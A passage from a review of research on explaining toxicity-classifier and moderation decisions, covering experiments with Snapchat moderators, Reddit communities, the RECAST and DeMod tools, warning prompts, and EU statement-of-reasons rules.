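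Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a way to limit this pull. They had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group had no help, another saw a single recommended law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

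| AI advice | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law far more often than people who saw a single recommendation, even though the wrong law still had the strongest arguments in its favour. A wrong single recommendation did the most harm when the law it recommended was close to the right one. When the advice was correct, the single recommendation did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the figures in the table are accurate, a single recommendation gives better results overall only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With correct advice, people were also quicker with a single recommendation, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236 seconds for arguments on both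 sides.

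## Studies of moderators' speed and accuracy

Professional moderators already know the rules, so they have less to learn from an explanation than crowdworkers do. But they judge so many posts that saving a second on each would be worthwhile. Calabrese, who co-designed the system that extracts the target and type of abuse from a post, worked with Neves and colleagues to test whether explanations made 25 moderators at Snapchat faster (*Explainability and Hate Speech*, 2024). Marking the relevant phrases in a post and labelling the role of each made the moderators about 7% faster. Quoting the rule that the post broke made no difference.

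### The Snapchat experiment

Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 with each of three displays. One display showed only the post, another added the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and the third tagged phrases in the post. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected characteristic (a trait, such as ethnic origin, that the policy protects), and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The policy rule for the same post is a long sentence about dehumanising speech in general that mentions neither immigrants nor parasites.

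The tags came from human annotators because the best software available could produce them with an F1 of only 53%. Calabrese and colleagues thought that so many errors would hide any benefit of correct tags.

No moderator saw the same post twice. About a third of the moderators started with each of the three displays, and each set of 800 posts appeared equally often with each display, so easier posts can't explain the results. The moderators knew the software was timing them. They took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03, so the analysis adjusted for each moderator's usual speed. It also adjusted for the length of the post.

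| Compared with the post alone | Policy rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Change in seconds per post | +0.02 (± 0.32) | −1.34 (± 0.32) |
| p-value | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |

The 1.34 seconds are 7.4% of the average time. Over 800 posts, which is about four hours of work, they add up to 18 minutes.

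The margin of ± 0.32 is probably too narrow for predicting how much another team would gain. The statistical model gave each moderator a different baseline speed but assumed that tags changed everyone's speed by the same amount. The individual results suggest that the change varied between moderators.

The order of the displays also mattered. Of the nine moderators who started with tags, three were slower with tags and two were faster. Of the other sixteen, none were slower with tags and seven were faster. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that everyone needed time to get used to the posts, which came from a research dataset. In a survey afterwards, 48% of the moderators said that the posts differed from their usual ones, for example in slang and topics.

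This probably didn't create the average gain, because similar numbers of moderators started with each display, and the policy rule showed no gain under the same conditions. But it makes the individual results hard to interpret, because a moderator who looked slower with tags may just have been new to the posts.

### When the tags were wrong

Calabrese and colleagues deliberately included errors. In each set, 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations. Another 10% were hateful but had wrong explanations, and the last 10% broke no rule but were explained as if they had.

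In one of the harmless posts, "Women like me are scum? Shut up", the writer is rejecting the insult. The correct tags mark "Shut up" as disagreement. The researchers removed that tag, leaving "Women" as the target and "are scum" as the dehumanising comparison. A word list could easily be wrong in the same way, because it normally leaves out words that lowered the score.

Neither type of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts. Wrong explanations had misled crowdworkers, and also the people reporting illegal posts in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues. The Snapchat moderators may have resisted the wrong explanations because they knew the policy well.

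The accuracy results are weaker evidence than the times. Calabrese and colleagues had to score the moderators against crowdworkers' labels, although platforms treat moderators' decisions as the standard. Also, because 90% of the posts broke the rules, a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90%. The moderators scored between 73% and 92% when they had no explanations.

The harmless posts are the best test of whether wrong tags mislead people, because wrong tags on hateful posts still pointed to a violation, and trusting them led to the right answer. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts per display, which gives 2,000 judgments per display. That is enough to reveal a large effect but perhaps not one of two or three percentage points. The moderators also chose only between "violation" and "no violation", so the experiment couldn't detect whether wrong tags would lead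 them to cite the wrong rule.

### What the moderators preferred

In the survey, 84% of the moderators preferred the tagged phrases, 8% preferred the policy rule and 8% had no preference. As the paper describes the question, moderators chose between the two kinds of explanation or said they had no preference, so it's unclear how many would rather have had the post alone. They also said how they had used each kind:

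| Use of the explanation | Policy rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Not at all | 12% | 8% |

Moderators' preferences were again a poor predictor of their speed. Twenty-one moderators preferred the tags, but only nine were significantly faster with them, so at least twelve preferred the tags without a measurable gain in speed. They may have had other reasons, such as feeling more certain or finding the work less tiring, but the survey didn't cover these.

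The moderators' main complaints were that some tags were wrong and that they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the marked phrases. They also said that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context make them unsure in their normal work. A word list might include an unfamiliar slang term, but it wouldn't give the term's meaning. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding a written explanation for difficult posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

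### Would the words alone have helped?

The experiment did not include a display that marked the same phrases without naming their roles. The time saved could have come from finding the phrases quickly, from the tags or from both, so it can't be attributed to a word list alone. The tags also reflect human readers' explanations of why a post breaks the policy. A list from LIME or SHAP names the words that moved a classifier's score, which may be different words.

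*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, comes closer to separating words from roles, though with crowdworkers. In the study, 100 people recruited through Clickworker judged whether texts were hate speech. Some displays highlighted phrases that expressed a hostile intent, such as a threat or an insulting comparison, while others highlighted mentions of a social group. Each type of display had a control with random highlighting.

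| Highlighted text | Accuracy | Seconds per text | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Hostile intent | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random, as a control for intent | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Social group | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random, as a control for group | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Highlighting the intent raised accuracy by 12 points, while highlighting the group barely changed it. People rated both as fairly helpful. The highlights came from a model trained on phrases that GPT-4o had picked out, so imperfect software can produce useful highlights. But unlike highlighting a mention of a group, marking a phrase as a threat or an insult comes close to giving the verdict.

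Crowdworkers took longer with every kind of highlighting, whereas the tags saved moderators at Snapchat time. Perhaps the crowdworkers, who were still working out what counts as hate speech, had to think about what the highlighting meant, while the moderators could match each tag to a rule they knew. Crowdworkers took longest with random highlighting, about 11 to 12 seconds more than with no highlighting. If the random highlighting caused the delay, an unfaithful or badly chosen word list could add more time than it saves.

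The differences in time may not be reliable, though. If each person saw only one display, each display had about 14 readers, and a few slow ones could account for a difference of several seconds. The Snapchat experiment avoided this problem by comparing each moderator's own performance across conditions.

### Whole messages instead of words

The words of a comment may matter less than the comment it answers. For example, a list of words from the reply "I agree" can't show whether the reply supports someone who wants to exclude a member of a group or someone who objects to the exclusion.

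In *CST*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce a system that shows moderators messages from a discussion instead of words from a comment. CST gives each message a risk score and ranks discussions by these scores. Within each discussion, it groups related messages, labels each group with a phrase from the original text, and picks messages from each group in turn. Every message keeps its exact wording and a link to its place in the thread.

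A moderator might have time to read only two messages from a discussion that contains "Leave the team", "Nobody wants you on the team" and "Your accent is ridiculous". The first two have the highest scores, so a moderator reading by score would miss the attack on the person's accent. Picking from each group would include it. In a test that selected three messages from each of 20 Chinese discussions on the social network Weibo, CST's selection contained an average of 58 harmful messages, compared with 55 when choosing by score alone.

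Wang and colleagues then compared the grouped messages with a "reference display" in a user study. Reviewers saw different discussions of similar difficulty in the two displays, with the order balanced and the same limit on how much they could read. The paper reports these results:

- The grouped display cut review time by at least 27.3%, measured as the median of each reviewer's own change.
- Reviewers' decisions were at least 94.7% accurate.
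- They missed at most 5.3% of the risky cases.
- They found the right source message and passage in at least 97.3% of the questions about sources.

The paper doesn't report how many reviewers took part or whether any were moderators. It also doesn't describe the reference display, which makes the time saving hard to interpret. If that display was a plain list of the same messages, the grouping saved the time, but if it contained other messages, their selection may also have helped. There is no separate accuracy figure for the reference display, so we can't tell whether the faster decisions were more or less accurate. The reviewers worked on controlled tasks, not in live moderation.

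These reviewers worked through discussions, where there is more reading to save than in the single posts the Snapchat moderators judged. The 27.3% saving is therefore not evidence that context saves more time than tagged phrases, which saved 7.4%.

There is still good reason to expect context to matter more than words in a discussion. Many toxicity classifiers score each comment separately, so a faithful explanation of the score can't include the previous comment, even though the moderator's decision often depends on it. For the comment "I agree", for example, even a perfectly faithful list would contain only the words "I" and "agree".

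### What volunteer moderators look for

Volunteers moderate most Reddit communities, using a queue of posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of these moderators, who averaged five years' experience and together moderated 408 communities. More than 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find more context before deciding.

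Moderators most often wanted to read the surrounding conversation, for instance to judge someone's tone. Many also checked the user's history. One moderator did this for borderline comments that might be sarcasm or a joke, to see whether the person had a record of trolling. Others looked up earlier moderation decisions, and a few searched the web to check facts. Reddit's newer interface shows excerpts of the discussion and the user's history beside the queue, but moderators who used it still left the queue to look for the same information.

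Context doesn't always change a moderator's decision. One moderator said that a comment that breaks the rules must be removed whatever the rest of the thread contains, but reads the thread anyway because other people in it have probably broken the same rule. A word list for the first comment wouldn't help the moderator find those other comments.

Many decisions are also too quick for an explanation to save much time. One moderator described clearing a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. At that pace, a 7.4% saving would be 0.3 seconds per item. 74.5% of the moderators had at some point worked on the same item as a colleague without coordinating. Most said this was rare or occasional, but one with a constant backlog complained about the wasted time. Better coordination could easily save a team like that more time than better explanations.

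Some moderators wanted clearer reasons for flags. One complained that users can choose among several reasons when they report spam, but the queue shows only "spam". This moderator wanted to know what the person reporting the post had objected to, which no analysis of the post's words can show.

The survey measured neither speed nor accuracy, and its participants may be unusually committed, since Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found their communities through forums where moderators discuss moderation. But interviews in other communities produced similar findings. In *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Jigsaw and the consultancy ReD Associates spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members. They covered 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and asked moderators to explain real decisions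 step by step. Moderators commonly checked a user's profile, earlier posts and nearby threads before removing anything.

The communities also applied their rules flexibly. One banned self-promotion except on "Promo Fridays". If a classifier flagged a post there for advertising, a list such as "my", "new" and "album" might correctly explain the flag, but the moderator would still need to check whether the post was made on a Friday.

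Perspective's users had told Jigsaw that its general classifiers often missed harms specific to their communities. After the interviews, Jigsaw built a prototype that lets moderators describe their guidelines in ordinary language and scores comments against them. A score for a particular guideline shows the moderator which rule might apply, as the tags at Snapchat did, but it does not necessarily point to any words. At a workshop with Jigsaw's staff, nine moderators also explored using AI to train new moderators, coordinate teams, keep records and gather the context for a decision.

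### Live chat

Live chat leaves even less time for explanations, because the conversation soon moves past a held message. On the streaming site Twitch, a tool called AutoMod holds risky messages until a moderator approves or rejects them, according to Twitch's developer documentation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the tool, explains that AutoMod detects unwanted content with machine learning, and that streamers can set its sensitivity separately for categories such as profanity and discrimination. They can also add their own list of blocked words.

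Twitch's AutoMod already provides something close to a word-list explanation. *EventSubAutoModMessageAutoMod*, a documentation page for the Twitch programming library Twurple, lists the data available for each held message. The data include a category, a level and the position of the text that caused the hold. A moderation tool could highlight and label that text, like a simpler version of the tags at Snapchat.

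When a blocked word triggers a flag, the marked text is the whole cause, but confirming this for a machine learning model would require deleting the marked text and running the model again. No published experiment appears to have measured whether the marks help Twitch's moderators decide faster or more accurately. Twitch could test this by hiding the marks from some moderators and comparing their speed and accuracy with those of moderators who see them.

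## Feedback to people whose comments are flagged

A moderator can only accept or reject a flagged comment, but its writer can change it. A wrong word list is therefore worse for the writer, who may waste time on an edit that doesn't help. The effect of a list is also easier to measure for writers, because researchers can compare the comment before and after the edit.

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built and tested RECAST, a tool that gives writers this kind of feedback. They first surveyed 100 American crowdworkers with social media accounts. Among those who had lost a post to moderation, 52% said they often or always got feedback when a person removed it, compared with 36% when software did. One respondent asked for "a rejection of a post with advice for fixing it before posting something", which is roughly what RECAST provides.

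### A live score, underlines and replacements

RECAST is a web page where people edit a comment while a BERT classifier scores it from 0 to 100. The classifier was trained on 312,735 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. A bar shows the score and updates with every edit. Each word is underlined, with darker lines for higher attention weights. Users can select part of the comment to see its score separately, and they can report mistakes to the developers through a form.

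RECAST also suggests replacements for some words. For each word with an attention weight above 0.2, the software collects ten words with similar meanings and the 20 words that BERT rates as most probable in that position. It discards any candidate that scores above 0.4 by itself or that doesn't lower the score of the whole comment. If any candidates are left, it highlights the word in yellow, and the user can swap one in with a click. Users can also select and replace a whole phrase, which would suit one like "your kind".

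### Why the tool uses attention

Wright and colleagues considered scoring the words with integrated gradients or with attention weights from BERT's last layer. Integrated gradients took 1,880 milliseconds and attention took 99, so only attention was fast enough for a display that changes as people type. They measured these times per batch of text on a graphics card from 2016, so the ratio of 19 to 1 is more informative than either number. Integrated gradients might be fast enough on newer hardware.

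Speed would be no advantage if attention picked the wrong words, so Wright and colleagues also checked whether the two methods flagged similar ones. They measured this with

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of flagged words. The average overlap was 0.82 on 7,979 comments from the training data. On 50 comments that the researchers had marked themselves, attention had an overlap of 0.87 with their marks and integrated gradients 0.86.

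The formula can overstate agreement because it divides by the size of the smaller set. If attention flags only "idiot" and integrated gradients flags "idiot" and four harmless words, the overlap is 1, although intersection over union is only 0.2. The researchers limited this problem by choosing cutoffs at which each method flags about a tenth of all words. Two random selections of that size would rarely match, so an overlap of 0.82 shows that the methods largely agree.

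Attention and integrated gradients could agree and both be wrong. Bastings and colleagues showed that integrated gradients did poorly at finding planted cues in BERT, so it is a poor standard for judging another method. The average agreement could also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Any reasonable method will flag "idiot" in a blunt insult, so a training set full of blunt insults will produce a high average even if attention regularly misses words like "you" or "gay" that have caused a false alarm.

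The comparison with the researchers' own marks has different weaknesses. They marked the words they thought made a comment toxic, so the overlap measures plausibility. They had also tuned the attention cutoff to match human marks as closely as possible, which makes a good match less surprising. The sample was small, at fifty comments.

A deletion test would have been more direct, and RECAST runs something close to one. A word turns yellow only if replacing it lowers the classifier's score, so every yellow word affects the score, at least when one of the suggested words takes its place. RECAST doesn't check its underlines this way. Because it looks for replacements only where attention is above 0.2, a word with less attention can't turn yellow, however much it affects the score. Testing every word would remove this limitation but take longer. With up to 30 candidates per word, a fifty-word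 comment could need 1,500 runs of the classifier.

### What people learned from it

Fifty crowdworkers tried RECAST. They first edited four comments in a plain text editor, then watched a video about the tool and used it to edit four others. The comments came from the Wikipedia data and from replies that Twitter had hidden as possibly offensive. Afterwards, 78% agreed that RECAST was easy to use, 70% that it helped make a comment less toxic, and 80% that it helped them understand how the classifier labels comments. The margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points.

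Nimmo and colleagues found that people's belief that they understand a classifier is weak evidence that they do. The written answers are more convincing evidence. Several people had noticed that the classifier responds more to individual words than to overall meaning, and often flags slang. One person tested the classifier and found that a profane declaration of loyalty to a friend scored 100%, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%.

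The person learned this about the classifier by typing sentences and watching the score, and could have learned it without the underlines.

### Lower scores, more toxic comments

Wright and colleagues then asked 1,458 other crowdworkers to rate the results. Each rater saw an original comment, an edit made with RECAST and an edit made in the plain editor, without knowing which edit was which. Raters judged that both kinds of edit kept the original meaning 60% of the time.

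The classifier still labelled 9.9% of the plain edits as toxic, but only 2.4% of the RECAST edits. Human raters, however, were on average more likely to call a comment toxic if someone had edited it with RECAST than if they had used only their own judgment.

Judging by the ratings, people using RECAST seldom made a mild comment worse, and did so less often than people using the plain editor. But they also made less progress with very toxic comments. The correlation between the toxicity of the original and that of the edit (Kendall's tau) was 0.15 with RECAST, which is only weakly significant (p < 0.1), and −0.03 without it.

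A live score probably encourages people to stop revising too early. With RECAST, the writer can swap one word at a time until the bar drops, whereas in a plain editor they have to imagine how a reader would take the comment and may end up rewriting all of it. Replacing "idiot" with "genius" in "You are a big fat idiot, stop spamming my userspace" might lower the score enough if the classifier reacts to insulting words, but the writer would still be insulting someone. Wright and colleagues cite the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

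The study's design might explain part of the difference. Everyone used the plain editor first, so they may have been tired or bored by the time they reached RECAST. They were also paid to edit strangers' comments, and someone who has just lost their temper might edit their own comment differently.

A more important limit for word lists is that the study compared a plain editor with the whole RECAST tool, so it can't separate the effects of the score, the underlines and the replacements. The underlines might have helped while the live score did harm, or the other way round. Even without help, people got about 90% of their edits past the classifier, compared with 98% with RECAST, so on these figures a site that only told people to rephrase would avoid most repeat flags.

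### Recourse and evasion

Wright and colleagues present RECAST as a form of recourse, meaning a way for people to find out what they could change to get a different decision. This could help someone who doesn't know that a word in their second language is offensive, or someone whose dialect the classifier misreads. If a classifier flags a harmless comment because of the word "gay", a faithful list at least lets the writer see why. Removing the word would get the comment published, but the writer had good reason to use it, and the classifier would keep making the same mistake. Reporting the error would be better, so the feedback form may be as important as the list.

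The same information helps people who want to publish abuse. Wright and colleagues mention that users adopted the spelling "thyghgapp" to get round a filter for the hashtag "thighgap". Software can't reliably offer recourse for harmless comments without also helping people get abusive ones past the filter, because it would have to distinguish between the two, and recourse is offered because the classifier sometimes gets this distinction wrong.

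RECAST offers no replacement that scores as toxic by itself, and the researchers say it has controls against use on explicit hate speech. They also argue that determined abusers already beat classifiers by trial and error, so the tool helps them little. This argument is reasonable for a site where people can resubmit as often as they like, but less so under Coral's one-revision rule, which is meant to prevent trial and error.

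Hiding only the words would do little to prevent evasion if the live score stayed visible. A writer could find the words that raise it by deleting each word in turn, checking the score and putting the word back, which is leave-one-out by hand. A site worried about evasion has to limit how many scores a writer can see. A single word list reveals much less than a score that updates with every keystroke.

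The score can cause other problems. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports on design workshops with 18 people, including moderators, experts on online hate and people who regretted messages they had sent. It found that some users might treat a high toxicity score as confirmation that an attack would hurt, or compete for the highest score. Others might feed the system misleading text to change what it learns.

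### Warnings that name no words

Most warnings that platforms show to writers don't explain anything. Twitter asked people to reconsider a reply if it detected "potentially harmful or offensive language", without showing them which words it meant. In an evaluation that Warner and colleagues cite, people deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered the prompt and revised another 22%. If a warning alone has this much effect, a study of word lists has to show that listing the words increases it.

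Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *Key to Kindness*, measured the effect of warnings with a control group. They built a phone keyboard that sends each message to Perspective and shows a prompt if the score is above 0.6. In December 2022, 575 people in the UK used it to answer six provocative message threads, three on a simulated WhatsApp and three on a simulated Twitter. The researchers varied three features of the prompt:

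- It appeared either while the person was typing or after they pressed "send".
- It either locked the keyboard or send button for 30 seconds or left them working.
- It said only that the message might be inappropriate, or it also gave the percentage score.

The control group got no prompts. None of the eight versions named a word.

The prompts lowered the toxicity scores of people's messages. People in the experimental groups wrote 203 messages that triggered a prompt, and 125 of these (62%) scored below the threshold when sent. The scores of flagged messages fell by an average of 0.27 points on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 in the control group, which was not significant. Showing the percentage did not affect the size of the drop.

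The effects of timing and delay depended on each other. The weakest version showed the prompt after people pressed "send", with no delay. Adding the 30-second lock to this version lowered the final score by another 0.15, as did showing the prompt during typing instead. Interviews with 17 participants suggest why the earlier prompt helped. After pressing "send", people felt committed to the message and had to reread all of it to find the problem, whereas a prompt during typing made the offending part easier to identify.

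A prompt during typing works as a crude word list. Perspective rescored the message after every word, so the prompt appeared right after the word that took the score over 0.6. That word would be "idiot" in "you idiot, you moron" and "kind" in "your kind". Both prompts could mislead the writer, because the first message needs both insults deleted and the second is flagged for the combination of "your" and "kind". Still, the writer learns where to look, and the prompt requires no extra computation.

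This also means that the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a warning from the effect of pointing to words. The prompts after "send" show the effect of a warning alone, but those during typing also point to a place in the message and arrive before the writer has finished. Either difference could explain the extra 0.15. Part of it could also be an artefact, because the first score for these messages is for an unfinished draft. Someone who had typed "I hate you" might have been about to add "for being so good at this", which would lower the score without any change of mind.

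The control group had only about 22 flagged messages, so the size of the warning's effect is uncertain, though there very likely was one. The larger problem is that Perspective both triggered the prompts and measured the improvement. RECAST showed that a classifier's score can drop without the message becoming less hurtful. That risk is smaller here because people had no underlines or live bar to guide their edits, but human ratings would have shown whether the messages improved.

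Some participants thought the prompts went to the wrong people. One man, whose message had triggered a prompt, said that others had sent him outright abuse but "because they didn't use naughty words they just got to carry on". Telling him which words had triggered the prompt wouldn't have satisfied him, since his complaint was about the messages Perspective didn't flag.

### Keywords with the verdict

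*DeMod* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets users of the Chinese social network Weibo check a post before publishing it. It gives a verdict on the post's toxicity, highlights the toxic keywords and explains in a sentence or two why they are toxic. It can also simulate how a chosen friend or relative would react, and rewrite the post in the user's own style. In one example, it highlights "bully" and "repulsive" in a post that criticises celebrities' fans, and suggests replacing "repulsive" with "troubling".

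DeMod prompts ChatGPT for the verdict and the keywords together, so the keywords are not attribution scores. They have the same weakness as other word lists that a language model gives to explain its own verdict. Li and colleagues did not test whether deleting the keywords changed the verdict.

Thirty-five Weibo users tried DeMod for a week. On average, each checked about seven posts and asked for a rewrite of between four and five. Thirty-three rated the verdicts as accurate, and 32 were willing to accept them, but only 16 rated the explanations as accurate. Most complaints were about the simulated friends, who didn't sound like the real ones, so the keywords can't be the only reason for the low figure. Users' willingness to accept the verdict had no significant relation to how accurate they found the explanation (p = 0.215), though with so few people, only a strong relation would have shown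 up.

The verdicts looked less reliable in a separate test on 6,431 labelled Weibo posts, half of them toxic. DeMod with GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Perspective, which is close to guessing. At DeMod's error rate, it would sometimes highlight keywords in a harmless post and explain fluently why they were toxic, and users who trusted the verdicts as much as these 35 did might rewrite the post.

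DeMod's rewrites raise the same question as RECAST's. After rewriting, only 170 of 3,211 toxic posts still counted as toxic. But DeMod checks each rewrite with its own detector and tries again if the rewrite fails, so the procedure is designed to produce text that a detector passes. Some users also complained that it turned criticism into neutral statements or even praise. One rewrite that still counted as toxic changed "Shanghai always discriminates" to "Shanghai has some biases", which is politer but makes the same accusation.

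The *DeMod* study had no control group, so it can't show that the tool improved anyone's posts, let alone that the keywords did. *Key to Kindness* had a control group but didn't show writers any keywords. None of these studies compared a faithful word list with random words from the comment, which would test the effect of the words themselves. In such a test, every writer would get the same warning with one of the two lists, and people who didn't know which list the writer had seen would rate the edited comments.

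### Rules that name the matched word

Sites that moderate with keyword rules can already show writers the exact word that triggered a rule, which fully explains the filter's decision. For example, Reddit's AutoModerator removes or holds posts that match patterns set by a community's moderators, and it can include the matched word in its message to the writer.

A newer Reddit feature called Post Guidance applies such rules while people are still writing. Moderators specify words or patterns that a post must contain or avoid. If a draft breaks a rule, the software shows a message, blocks the post or does both. Many of the rules are unrelated to toxicity. For instance, every title on the question-and-answer forum r/AskReddit must end with a question mark.

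*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested the feature in a randomised trial with 97,616 people in 33 communities. Half of the people had Post Guidance, and the researchers followed everyone for 28 days.

| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
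| Posts not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but an estimated 5.8% more of their posts stayed up (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 11.2%). Other users reported their posts 9.4% less often, and the posts received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes. Some of those extra comments and upvotes might otherwise have gone to the control group, because posts from both groups competed in the same communities.

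AutoModerator removed 35% fewer posts by people who had Post Guidance, partly because Post Guidance blocks some posts that AutoModerator would otherwise have removed. Removals by human moderators did not fall significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled each other out. Some people gave up on posts that would have broken the rules, while others learned which word was forbidden and disguised it, for example with punctuation.

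To look for such evasion, they compared only people who had submitted a post. In this group, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from people with Post Guidance. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may be biased, because Post Guidance changes who submits a post, and those who persist after a warning may include more people who don't care about the rules. But removals by moderators also rose more in communities that had relied heavily on AutoModerator, where people could use the new messages to work out the old filter. This is the best field evidence on evasion, and it suggests that exact explanations help some people get round the rules, even though the overall effect was positive.

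The trial tested explanations of fixed-pattern rules, not word lists from a classifier. These explanations were always faithful, and writers who followed them were certain to satisfy the rule. The trial also can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of blocking, because Post Guidance could do both and no group had its posts blocked without being given a reason.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using machine learning for rules such as "be kind", which no pattern can capture, but warn that moderators would lose some transparency and control. Reddit has since tested such a feature, Rules Hub, with moderators from more than 700 communities (Android Authority, 2026). It uses a language model to enforce a community's rules and could eventually take over much of AutoModerator's work. Writers would then no longer have a matched word that fully explains a removal.

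### Reasons given after a removal

An explanation given after a comment is removed can also influence what the person posts next. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts. People who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having later posts removed, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The explanations often taught people about the community's norms.

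This study was observational. Moderators choose whom to give reasons to, and they may take more trouble over someone who seems to have made an honest mistake and would have been less likely to offend again anyway. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a survey by some of the same researchers, has a similar weakness. It asked 907 Reddit users about their removed posts, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

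Later studies report similar results. Warrington College of Business describes an analysis of about 10,000 Reddit users, who broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they received an explanation or guidelines. *Who, Why, and How*, which covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, found higher compliance after moderation by bots than by people. This may be only because bots handle clearer rules, such as requiring a tag, which are easier to follow.

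None of these studies tests attribution lists. The explanations covered which rule people had broken or what the community expects, and a list containing "idiot" provides neither. If people change their behaviour because they learn the rule, a site could get the benefit without explaining its classifier.

European law also emphasizes the rule that was broken. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, or suspend an account, because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term the service relied on, why the content violates it, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether the service used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. The article doesn't require attribution scores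 or a list of words. A list might help state the facts, but it couldn't replace the explanation of which term the comment broke.

*Explaining Toxicity in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and Smith, 2025) proposed comparing attribution with other ways of explaining penalties to players. Players would see fictional penalty notices with three kinds of explanation: the chat log that led to the penalty, which games normally show; an edited version of the message that would have been acceptable; and the message with its toxic words highlighted.

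*Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) tested six explanations of an automated temporary ban. Methods from explainable AI had only minor benefits over the best explanation that games already use. Players' sense of fairness and emotional response depended most on whether the explanation gave evidence for the decision. A quotation from the chat log provides such evidence without attribution scores. The experiment measured how players felt about a ban, not whether they behaved better after it.
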